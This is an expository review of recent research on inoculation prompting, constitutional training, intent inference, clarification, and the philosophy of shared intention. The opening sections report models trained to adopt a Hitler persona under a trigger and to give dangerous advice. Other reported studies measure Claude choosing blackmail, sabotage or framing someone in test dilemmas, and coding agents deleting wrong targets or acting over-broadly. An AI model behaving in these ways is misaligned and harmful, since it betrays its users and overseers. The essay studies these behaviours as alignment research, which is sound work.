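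This arithmetic doesn't require the model to represent a trainer or a purpose. On Grice's analysis, a hearer responds to a request partly because she recognises the speaker's intention, whereas here the request only has to raise a probability.

### When the fault comes back

If a pupil understood why his driving instructor had asked him to stall the car, he might stall it again when she asked, but not because she said "Don't stall today" or mentioned the clutch. Similarly, a model that understood the purpose of an inoculation would show the fault only in the exercise it was meant for.

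*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all included the same unusual formatting request. When the researchers asked the model its name in that format, it said it was Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and then testing without it cut this to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten runs. When they put the prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent.

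The persona also came back under "When roleplaying, be funny!", at rates from zero to 90 per cent depending on the training run, and under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which is hard to explain as obedience alone. With a second inoculation prompt, about answering as a famous person of the twentieth century might, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original.

In another experiment, the training prompts were requests for insecure code with an honest, legitimate reason, such as teaching a class about security. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions were framed as material for a class, 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even though the framing included a statement that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. With the same training data and class framing, only 0.3 per cent of GPT-4o's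 answers were misaligned. A learner that had understood the explanation would write insecure code for security classes, but would have no reason to give a teacher misaligned answers to other questions, such as that women belong in the kitchen.

In a third case, the training prompt told the model to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to be truthful and helpful about everything else. When tested with the same prompt, GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers to questions that weren't trivia, although the prompt ruled them out. It did so on 21.6 per cent of these questions after training on another model's wrong answers, and on 11.6 per cent after training on its own. Training on its own answers stopped the misbehaviour under similar and opposite prompts, which suggests that part of the misbehaviour comes from imitating text the model wouldn't have written.

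In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model a fuller explanation in advance. They invented a new token and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AI systems misbehave for research purposes in the context the token marks, and behave normally elsewhere. Then they trained it to give dangerous advice with the token in its prompt. Without the token, it gave such advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model not trained on the documents. But telling it that it was "in quarantine mode", without using the token, raised the rate to 51 per cent, and "simulation mode" raised it to 43 per cent. In related models trained by reinforcement learning, negating the training prompt often still brought out the misbehaviour, though the strength of this effect varied widely between runs.

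The similarity of a prompt's wording to the training prompt doesn't always determine whether it triggers the trained behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on five kinds of bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. On average, it misbehaved in 1.2 per cent of answers with no prompt and 48.1 per cent with the training prompt. For a range of other prompts, they compared the network's internal state just before it answered with its state during training. The similarity between these states predicted how much each prompt brought back the misbehaviour (a rank correlation of 0.89) better than a standard measure of text similarity did (0.67).

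These models seem to respond to whatever puts them in a state similar to their state during training. A sentence and its negation can both do this, perhaps because they concern the same subject. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that the models respond to words and ignore meaning. However, the evidence is only correlational and comes from one family of models.

Showing a model examples of what not to generalise helps limit the spread of unwanted traits. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested six such traits with prompts that didn't ask for them, including negations such as "You do not give reckless financial advice." After ordinary inoculation, the average strength of the traits ranged from 21 to 79 on a 100-point scale. They then took the 5 per cent of training examples that were free of the trait, repeated them until they made up a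 quarter of the training, and paired them with varied prompts, some of which told the model to reject the inoculation request. The range fell to between 5 and 32.

The same clean examples helped less when they were repeated with the inoculation prompt still attached, so the gain came partly from the text around them. But a pupil who understood "stall the car so you know what it feels like" wouldn't also need lessons in which he obeyed the instruction "Don't stall."

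Developers who use inoculation therefore have to consider who can type the prompt. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, note that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6. They tested Dymkiewicz and colleagues' version on several models and kinds of bad advice. Where the test was informative, typing the English prompt back in made 12 to 32 per cent of answers misaligned. Replacing the prompt with a specially trained token that users cannot type reduced this to at most 8 per cent. Their analysis suggests that the model still has the trait, and that removing the token only makes the trait hard to elicit.

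### Giving reasons on purpose

Unlike an inoculation prompt, which requests behavior the trainers don't want, a constitution, as AI companies use the word, describes the behavior they do want. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Its earlier guidance was a list of separate principles, while the new document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. For example, it generally gives top priority to not undermining human oversight, on the grounds that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it.

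The best available measurements of whether giving reasons helps come from Anthropic itself. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on several datasets. They measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by doing so.

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
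|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it behaves well and discusses the ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The second and third rows come close to the test with the driving pupils. The assistant turned down every chance to misbehave in both, but it was more likely to explain why in the third. The fourth row was less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Yet three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test.

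Besides the reasons, the second and third rows differed in the instructions Claude had when it wrote the answers. It wrote the plainer answers without special instructions, so it was already likely to produce them and had little to learn from them. It wrote the others with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and the researchers deleted these instructions before training. On the explaining-away account, deleting an instruction has the opposite effect to adding one, so the model has to learn to behave as instructed without seeing the instruction.

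Another of their results fits this reading. When they put an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training, misbehaviour fell by more, much as in the last row of the flattery table, even though that instruction gives no reason to behave well. The advice data is better evidence that reasons help, but the rewriting step, which mattered a lot there, may also have improved the answers in other ways.

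Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents weren't written for the blackmail test. The result shows that describing a character can change behaviour in situations the description doesn't cover. But the study compared these models with one that hadn't been trained on the documents, rather than one trained on the same rules without the reasons. The evidence that models learn more from reasons than from rules is therefore weak. A direct test would train one model on the rules with reasons and another on the rules alone, using the same examples and amount of text.

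The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, and models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. But after this training, the models could still answer "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. To that extent, the models had learned what the document says about Claude without consistently applying it to themselves.

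## How language models interpret, act on and ask about requests

A model may also infer what a user wants but fail to act on it in its reply. Suppose the basil's owner repots a plant for the first time and sends a chatbot a photograph with the words "Here it is in its new pot." He may want congratulations, or he may want to know what he did wrong. The chatbot has to work out which he wants and provide it, and it should ask if the conversation doesn't make this clear. A model can be good at inferring, acting or asking and still be bad at the other two, so it helps to test them separately.

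### What a model represents and what it does

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) uses pairs of messages that differ only in their openings. In one pair, for example, both messages end by presenting a birdhouse and saying that it works now. In the first message, the sender opens by saying he is proud of what he has made, which suggests that he wants recognition. In the second, he opens by asking the reader to be blunt about its flaws. The pairs cover 60 objects, with eight phrasings of each wish.

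Kwon then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal state of the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B just before it began to reply. Kwon used seven of the eight pairs of phrasings for training and the eighth for testing, so that the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. The probe identified the sender's wish every time, while a classifier that only counted words had an accuracy of 0.48, about the same as guessing. The probe's accuracy was 0.74 at the model's sixth layer and reached 1.00 only at the 24th, which suggests that the model computes the distinction gradually from the context.

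Only the senders who wanted criticism had asked for something, so the probe might have detected just the presence of a request. But when both kinds of sender made an explicit request, the probe still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on four models, compared with 0.69 for word counts. It also scored 0.99 on two models trained only to predict text, so training on human feedback did not produce the distinction.

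Wishes that the sender only hints at are a harder test. Someone who says his birdhouse is a birthday present for his mother probably wants to hear that it is lovely, while someone who is putting it in his portfolio probably wants to hear about its faults. Probes identified these wishes with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy across six models, but they may have been detecting warmth, since birthdays are a warmer subject than portfolios. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, accuracy fell to between 0.63 and 0.83, which is better than guessing but much weaker evidence of a general grasp of what people want.

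Qwen2.5-3B respected the wish for recognition in 65 per cent of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. Kwon raised the figure to 98 per cent by shifting the network's internal state, at a later layer, in the direction that distinguishes a wish for recognition from a wish for criticism. Stating the wish in an instruction worked about as well, at 93 per cent. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure to 45 per cent. Kwon thinks the model interpreted this as permission to help.

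| Model | Respected the wish for recognition | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe scored 1.00 on all six models, but only the top three in the table clearly failed to act on what the probe detected. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Phi-3.5-mini did best and only Qwen2.5-3B is smaller.

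A probe shows only that a network contains information, which the network may never use. The probe results therefore don't establish that the other three models detect what the sender wants and then disregard it. The shift is better evidence, because random shifts of the same size didn't have the same effect. But it also changed replies to senders who had asked for criticism. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of these senders who received any criticism fell from 77 to 7 per cent and from 80 to 12 per cent. The shift seems to make a model respond as if the sender wanted recognition, whatever the sender wrote.

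Kwon also tested a contrast between people who want support with a difficulty and people who want it solved. Probes distinguished the two groups with an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.86, but random shifts changed the replies about as much as the learned shift did. The causal evidence therefore comes mainly from one contrast, in small open models. Some replies that Kwon counted as failures may also not have disappointed the user, since someone proud of what they made may not mind a gentle suggestion.

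### Working out what a speaker implies

If someone asks his flatmate whether she watered the basil and she says, "I was in Leeds all week," she means no. In LUDWIG, a test of implicature, the model has to decide whether an indirect answer like this one means yes or no. People get 86.2 per cent right on average, and Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, got 82.7 per cent.

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, raised the model's score to 86.5 per cent by training it to consider what the speaker could have said instead, which is the comparison at the heart of the Rational Speech Acts model. The method needs no human labels:

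1. The model invents situations in which someone implies something, each with a question and an answer.
2. The same model judges these problems, and the developers discard the half it is least confident about.
3. The model solves the rest with an instruction to compare the speaker's words with what she would probably have said if she had meant something else.
4. The developers delete that instruction and train the model on the solutions it judged correct, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted.
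5. Reinforcement learning then rewards new answers that the original model judges correct.

To test whether the comparison mattered, Park and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with a general instruction to think about the speaker's meaning.

| Test | Before training | General instruction | Comparison with alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUDWIG (indirect yes or no) | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
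| PragMega (several kinds of implied meaning) | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| MetoQA ("the kettle is boiling", said of the water) | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Both kinds of practice produced much of the gain. The comparison added two points on LUDWIG, which could be chance (three repeated runs averaged 85.1 per cent), but it made a larger difference on MetoQA. On PragMega, it cut overly literal readings from 30 to 15 and cases in which the model missed the speaker's purpose from 40 to 22, but it didn't reduce unsupported inferences. Considering alternatives helps a model find a hidden meaning, but it doesn't show whether the context supports it.

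Multiple-choice tests don't show how uncertain an interpretation is. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game in which one player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale between two opposites. For 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), one person's clue was "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76. The largest models guessed almost as accurately as people, and in most model families the best model's average guesses correlated with people's at above 0.9. But people's guesses varied more than the models', so the models captured the typical interpretation better than the range of reasonable ones. Adding an explicit Rational Speech Acts calculation made the models significantly better at giving clues but not at interpreting them. The study tested GPT-4.1 and other models of that time, and models have improved a good deal since.

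A model that has grasped a request should also give much the same answer however the user words it. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) divide the variation in a model's numerical answers into three parts:

intent share = variance of the average answers to different requests / total variance

wording share = average variance between wordings of the same request / total variance

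remainder = average variance between repeated answers to the same wording / total variance

For example, we might ask how many litres of water a basil plant needs during a two-week holiday and a four-week one, and word each question in two ways. Suppose the average answers are 2 and 3 litres for the two wordings of the two-week question, and 5 and 6 litres for those of the four-week question. Suppose also that repeated answers to the same wording have a variance of 1. The averages for the two questions are 2.5 and 5.5 litres, so the variance between questions is 2.25. The variance between wordings of the same question is 0.25. Adding the variance of 1 between repeated answers gives a total of 3.5. The intent share is therefore 64 per cent and the wording share 7 per cent, and the remaining 29 per cent comes from variation between repeated answers.

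Kunievsky and Evans asked five open models 24 such questions, each with 12 sets of details and ten wordings. They produced the wordings by translating the questions through a series of languages and back into English. The intent share was about 20 per cent for the two small LLaMA models and about 50 per cent for the three larger models. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, while the small ones mostly gave answers that varied from one attempt to the next.

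"Intent" here means what the question asks for, such as an estimate for two weeks instead of four. A model could get a high intent share by noticing the number in the question, without inferring anything the user left unsaid, and its answers could still be consistently wrong. The measure is therefore better for detecting whether phrasing sways a model than for showing that the model understands people.

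### Asking for clarification in conversation

Even a perfect listener sometimes has too little information to tell what a speaker means. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how people and models maintain common ground, the assumptions both parties share and know they share. They compared two collections of conversations with OpenAI's models to MultiWOZ, a collection in which people played the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn, for example as a clarification, a correction or a follow-up question.

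One study reports that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify. The humans in this comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6 per cent of turns, while the models did so in 2 per cent. People who played the assistant also clarified in 2 per cent of turns, so the comparison doesn't show that models clarify less than a person in the same role would.

Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of their turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants. Users corrected the assistant or restated their request in about 23 per cent of their turns with a model and 7 per cent of their turns with a person. People may have brought different tasks to the models, which could account for part of these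 differences.

Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In one of the collections, 12 per cent of users' first reactions showed a misunderstanding, but after a reaction that showed one, the chance that the next would too was 30 per cent. One misunderstanding may lead to another, or some requests may be difficult throughout.

To test models directly, Shaikh and colleagues first trained a separate model to predict, from an opening message alone, whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or follow up. They used its most confident correct predictions to build RIFTS, a set of 1,740 messages. A model passes if it asks the right sort of question when the prediction indicates that one is needed, and answers without asking otherwise. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of the time passed on 23 per cent of the messages on average. They nearly always passed when no question was needed,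 but only 2 per cent of the time when one was. For messages where the predictor predicted trouble, the researchers then added an instruction to ask a question, which raised a small Llama model's score to 54 per cent.

That is a large improvement on the benchmark, but the benchmark may count too many messages as needing clarification. One such message is "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people would rather get a list of causes than a question back. The predictor was only modestly better than chance overall, scoring 0.61 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

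### Agents with incomplete instructions

An agent, a language model that can run commands and change files, can do more harm by deleting the wrong database than a model does by giving an unnecessary answer about tailbone pain. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderspecBench, a benchmark built from 69 families of tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old versions of code or rolling back a release. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the way a real tool behaves.

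Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208. The versions vary in how clearly they describe the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, an instruction might name a file in full or refer to "the old one" when there are several old ones. The agents could act without confirmation, and a program compared the system before and after to identify what they had changed.

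In the table, the harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. An action is over-broad if it goes further than the task required. One run can involve both a wrong target and an over-broad action, so the columns overlap.

| Harness and model | Did only what was intended | Wrong target | Over-broad action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
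| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |

These are shares of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing. In the runs where agents acted, they acted on a wrong target or went too far 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the time, depending on the combination. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most mistakes, because it acted in 83 per cent of runs and hardly ever asked. It would have looked like the best agent if Ji and colleagues had counted only completed tasks.

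Vagueness about the target did the most harm. When the instruction identified the target exactly, 68 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest references, only 9 per cent were, and 75 per cent involved a wrong target. Vagueness about the action mattered less, because an agent that knew the target could often work out what to do.

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5 per cent). In the assistance game with the household robot, a mistake that nobody can undo is a strong reason to ask first, but these agents didn't behave as though they had taken that into account. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent a definite question to ask, such as which branch to delete, whereas danger alone doesn't show what information is missing.

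How often an agent asks questions also depends on its harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes it easier to ask the user a question. The instructions were deliberately incomplete and no human checked the agents' actions, so the error rates don't predict how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use.

### What an answer could put right

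In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of missing information an agent could recover by asking. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file might become a request for a suitable summary, or might name the file but not what to do with it. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and met every constraint in the complete version.

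Nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what an answer would have achieved, using the same model's results in the same harness on the complete version of the task:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the agent's average success rate with complete information. For example, if an agent that succeeds two times in three with complete information asks and then fails, that run counts as two thirds of a success.

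| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
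| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Clarification would have helped most when the goal was missing, almost tripling the success rate. It would have helped very little when constraints were missing, because the agents rarely asked about them. Without the constraints, the agents finished the task as often as they did with complete instructions, but they broke a rule every time.

Some of the rules that nobody told the agent concerned access to protected information. A careful human assistant might have checked before opening such files, so failing an agent for breaking these rules may be less harsh than it seems. The estimates are optimistic in assuming that a single answer would supply everything the instruction had left out, since a real user might answer only the question that the agent asked.

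An agent that never asks clarifying questions may still produce work that looks reliable. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep-research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations. They first looked at how three junior researchers had revised questions that got unsatisfactory answers. The researchers had most often left out the scope (such as a period or population), the correct technical terms, or their preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from existing benchmark questions and scored the agents' answers against what the complete questions required.

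They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table gives the results for one benchmark, ResearchQA, with all three kinds of detail removed where a question had them.

| Agent | Asked | Assumed | Didn't notice | Score with the complete question | Score with the vague question |
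|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.33 |

On the other two benchmarks, the scores fell by 26 to 53 per cent. For the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the sources supported the claims about as often as before. In one case, the complete question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, the answer was mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score halved. A reader who checked the citations might not discover that the report had answered a different question.

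In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed a problem. This doesn't mean that stating assumptions is harmful, because, as Wen and colleagues point out, agents may overlook gaps that are small and easy to fill correctly, and notice the ones that are hard to fill. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see it and object.

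### Training a model to ask when it is worth it

Rewarding an agent just for asking questions would make it ask too many. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on how much its questions improve the result, whereas REVOIR, discussed earlier, estimates the value of a question while it is helping someone.

Their example is an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about him but wouldn't help with the choice. Asking when he has to arrive could settle it. They define the value of asking about z, after a conversation h, as:

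g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Q is the score the agent can expect if it asks about z and then continues, and V is the score it can expect if it continues in its own way, which may include asking questions of its own. The score includes any cost that the test sets for bothering the user. Training repeats these steps:

1. Starting from the same conversation, with the same hidden goal for a simulated user, the agent completes the task several times after asking about z and several times without being made to ask.
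2. The difference between the two average scores is the measured value of the question.
3. A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict this value from the conversation.
4. The agent learns from the same attempts, becoming more likely to repeat what led to higher scores.
5. The controller's predictions help to choose which questions to try next.

When the system is in use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, but only if that value is above zero.

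The measurements have to be repeated because a question's value depends on the agent. In an invented example, an agent averages 0.8 when it asks about the arrival time and 0.5 when it doesn't, so the question is worth 0.3. Training might then teach the agent to check the user's calendar, raising its score without the question to 0.75. The question would then be worth only 0.05, which might not justify interrupting the user. When Huang and colleagues fitted the controller to the untrained agent and left it unchanged while the agent learned, average scores were 1.3 to 6.7 points lower in the six settings they checked.

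On a travel-planning test, Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, scored 26.7 per cent without training, 50.5 per cent with the best alternative method and 63.7 per cent with CLEAT. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten main comparisons, although some of its leads were too small to mean much. Most of the improvement in travel planning remained without the controller, so the agent itself had learned to ask better questions or make better use of the answers.

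In all six settings, the agent scored lower when it chose which questions to try by how much their answers would reveal than when it chose by predicted value. In two of them, the first method did worse than having no such guidance. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns that the agent needed for the task.

This training depends on simulated users because a real person can't repeat a conversation with the same needs and no memory of earlier attempts. The controller also chooses from a prepared list of things to ask about. If a test doesn't penalize questions, any question with a small expected benefit looks worthwhile, however much it might irritate the user. Even after training, the agent resolved every missing point in only 35 per cent of requests that lacked information, and every false assumption in 51 per cent of requests that contained one.

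False assumptions are harder to catch when the user and the model share them. Suppose a company tests an agent's hacking skills and tells it that every system it can reach is simulated, but someone has connected the agent to the internet by mistake. The testers and the agent both assume the systems are simulated, so the agent may break into a real one without seeing any reason to ask.

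## What shared intention requires

A chatbot that asks its user a good question is adjusting to what he wants, but people can adjust to each other without doing anything together. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines walking down Fifth Avenue with a friend while a stranger happens to walk beside them at the same speed. All three watch where the others are going and avoid bumping into them, but only the two friends are walking together.

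Smooth coordination doesn't explain the difference. The stranger and the friends may each be doing whatever suits them best given what the others are doing, and everyone may know it. Game theorists would call this an equilibrium. Even then, the stranger could be waiting for a chance to get in the friends' way. He expects all three of them to keep walking down the street, but he doesn't intend it.

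### Bratman's conditions

Bratman's account of shared intention starts from how one person plans. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) gives the example of intending to visit a sister in Boston next month. The intention raises the question of how to get there and rules out buying a ticket to Paris for the same dates. It also leaves details for later, such as how to get from the airport to her house. A shared intention similarly coordinates two people's actions and plans, and gives them a framework for bargaining over the details.

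In the version Bratman published in 1993, you and I share an intention to do something together, J, if:

1. I intend that we J, and you intend that we J;
2. each of us intends that we J because of both these intentions and in line with them, by way of subplans that mesh;
3. all of this is common knowledge between us.

Subplans mesh when they can all be carried out together. Common knowledge, like common ground, is out in the open between the two people. The description of the activity in "we J" must not already imply sharing, or the account would be circular. "Walking down the street together" meets this requirement because it can also be true of someone and a stranger who happens to be walking alongside.

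Bratman first offered conditions of this kind as both necessary and sufficient. He later claimed only that they are sufficient, according to *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, from the course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science. Two people who fail to meet one of these conditions might therefore still share an intention in some other way.

### Two people painting a house

In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), Bratman points out that two people can paint a house without cooperating, because neither may know that the other is there, or neither may care. If Ruth intends only to paint the front and Sam only to paint the back, neither intends that they paint the house.

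Ruth and Sam might both intend that they paint it and still not share the intention. For example, each might plan to threaten the other into working. Bratman calls the equivalent case for walking the "mafia" sense of "we are going for a walk". Ruth and Sam each want the joint result, but neither intends to reach it through the other's own intention to paint, so their intentions don't interlock, as the second condition requires.

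The same condition requires each person to intend that their subplans mesh. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, one person plans to paint the whole house green and the other plans to paint it purple. Ruth and Sam could disagree like this and still share an intention, as long as each intends to settle on a plan that both can carry out. But if Sam plans to replace Ruth's green paint with purple while she is at lunch, he doesn't intend their subplans to mesh. Because the condition is about what they intend, they could share an intention and still never agree on a colour, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency* observe. They can also have different reasons for painting, since Ruth may want to sell the house and Sam may just enjoy the work.

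If each person had all these intentions but thought the other knew nothing about them, the common knowledge condition would fail. Neither could then say, "Since we're painting the house, who should do the windows?"

Mutual responsiveness connects the shared intention with what Ruth and Sam do. When Sam falls behind, Ruth starts on the wall he would have painted next, and when she moves the ladder, he changes his plans. Two soldiers fighting to the death also respond closely to each other, so Bratman adds that the responses must track the joint activity that both people intend.

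Shared cooperative activity also requires mutual support. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists it as one of three features, along with mutual responsiveness and commitment to the joint activity. If Sam can't reach the gutters, Ruth should be willing to hold the ladder. In the 2008 paper, Bratman derives a minimal willingness to help from the intention itself. Ruth intends that they both paint, so Sam's painting is part of what she intends, and a rational person takes the necessary steps towards what she intends. If she merely expected him to paint, she would have no such reason to help. But if any help would be too burdensome for her, she might have the intention without being disposed to help him.

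The philosopher David Velleman asked how Ruth can intend that she and Sam paint the house when Sam could refuse. His worry was that intending something settles what will happen, and Ruth can settle only what she does. Bratman replies by adding a condition called persistence interdependence, under which each person will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does. This might hold because painting alone would be no fun, because the ladder needs two people, or because they have promised each other. Ruth can then predict that if she keeps intending to paint the house with Sam, he will too, and that the house will get painted as a result. In this limited sense, the outcome is up to each of them.

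### Gilbert's joint commitment

Suppose Sam puts down his brush at noon and says, "I'm going home." On Bratman's account, their shared intention ends when he changes his mind. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks Sam can't end it by himself, and that Bratman's account leaves out this essential feature of shared intention.

Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, describes Queenie and Rom, who are walking to a nearby town to shop. When Queenie slows down, Rom tells her off mildly and she apologises. Later she stops and says she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that, and if anyone asked him why not, "We're on our way to the shops" would seem a complete answer.

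On Gilbert's account, people share an intention exactly when they have a joint commitment to intend something as a body, which commits them to act, as far as possible, like a single agent with that intention. They create the commitment by openly expressing their readiness for it, as when Ruth says, "Shall we paint the house?" and Sam says, "Sure." Because they made the commitment together, they can only cancel it together, unless they had a prior understanding that one of them could cancel it alone.

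The commitment also gives each of them a claim on the other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Gilbert argues that someone who helped to determine what both people ought to do has the standing to demand that the other do it. Ruth can therefore rebuke Sam for leaving, but a neighbour who sees him go can't. She might still be wrong to rebuke him, for example if he is ill. These obligations are not moral ones, so two burglars can owe it to each other to turn up for a burglary that neither ought to commit.

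Gilbert objects that Bratman's structure is unstable because it consists of personal intentions, and any person can destroy the shared intention by dropping his own at will. A joint commitment survives a change of mind, so it gives people a firmer basis for planning and bargaining.

Bratman replies that his structure is stable enough on its own. Rational planners don't reconsider their plans without new information, and each person can trust the other to continue because their intentions depend on each other. Promises and moral obligations often add further support, but Bratman treats them as separate from shared intention. Two admirers of Ayn Rand could tell each other that neither has any obligations and still play well together in a string quartet. Their intentions, plans and skill would explain how they stay in time. Gilbert answers a similar example by saying that such people have a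 side agreement to act as if they had no obligations. That is possible, but if a side agreement can explain away any counterexample, it is hard to see what would count against her theory.

Bratman's reply doesn't remove one drawback of interdependence, which is that if Sam loses interest, Ruth will also stop intending that they paint the house. A joint commitment would give Sam a reason to stay or to ask Ruth to release him, but he could still leave. It would make the activity more stable only if people recognise such commitments.

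In *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, Michael and Butterfill (2022) tested people's intuitions using one of Gilbert's examples. Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way up each secretly decides to go only halfway. They then meet Pam, who asks how far they are going, and Olive says to the top. Gilbert thinks her answer is correct because they still share the intention. Bratman thinks a shared intention ends once either of them changes their mind.

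In the second of three experiments, 91 people each read one of three versions of the story, in which Olive told Pam, "We will walk to the top of the hill." They then rated how much they agreed with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

| Version of the story | Olive's answer was accurate | Ned and Olive had a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| They planned the hike together and haven't changed their minds | 4.50 | 4.19 |
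| They planned it together, but each has secretly decided to stop halfway | 2.44 | 2.93 |
| They were hiking separately and happened to meet | 2.71 | 3.00 |

On Gilbert's account, the second row should resemble the first, but it was much closer to the third. However, Olive knew she wasn't going to the top, so people may have marked her answer down for dishonesty. Ratings of whether the hikers had an obligation didn't differ significantly between the versions, perhaps because "obligation" seemed too strong a word for a casual walk.

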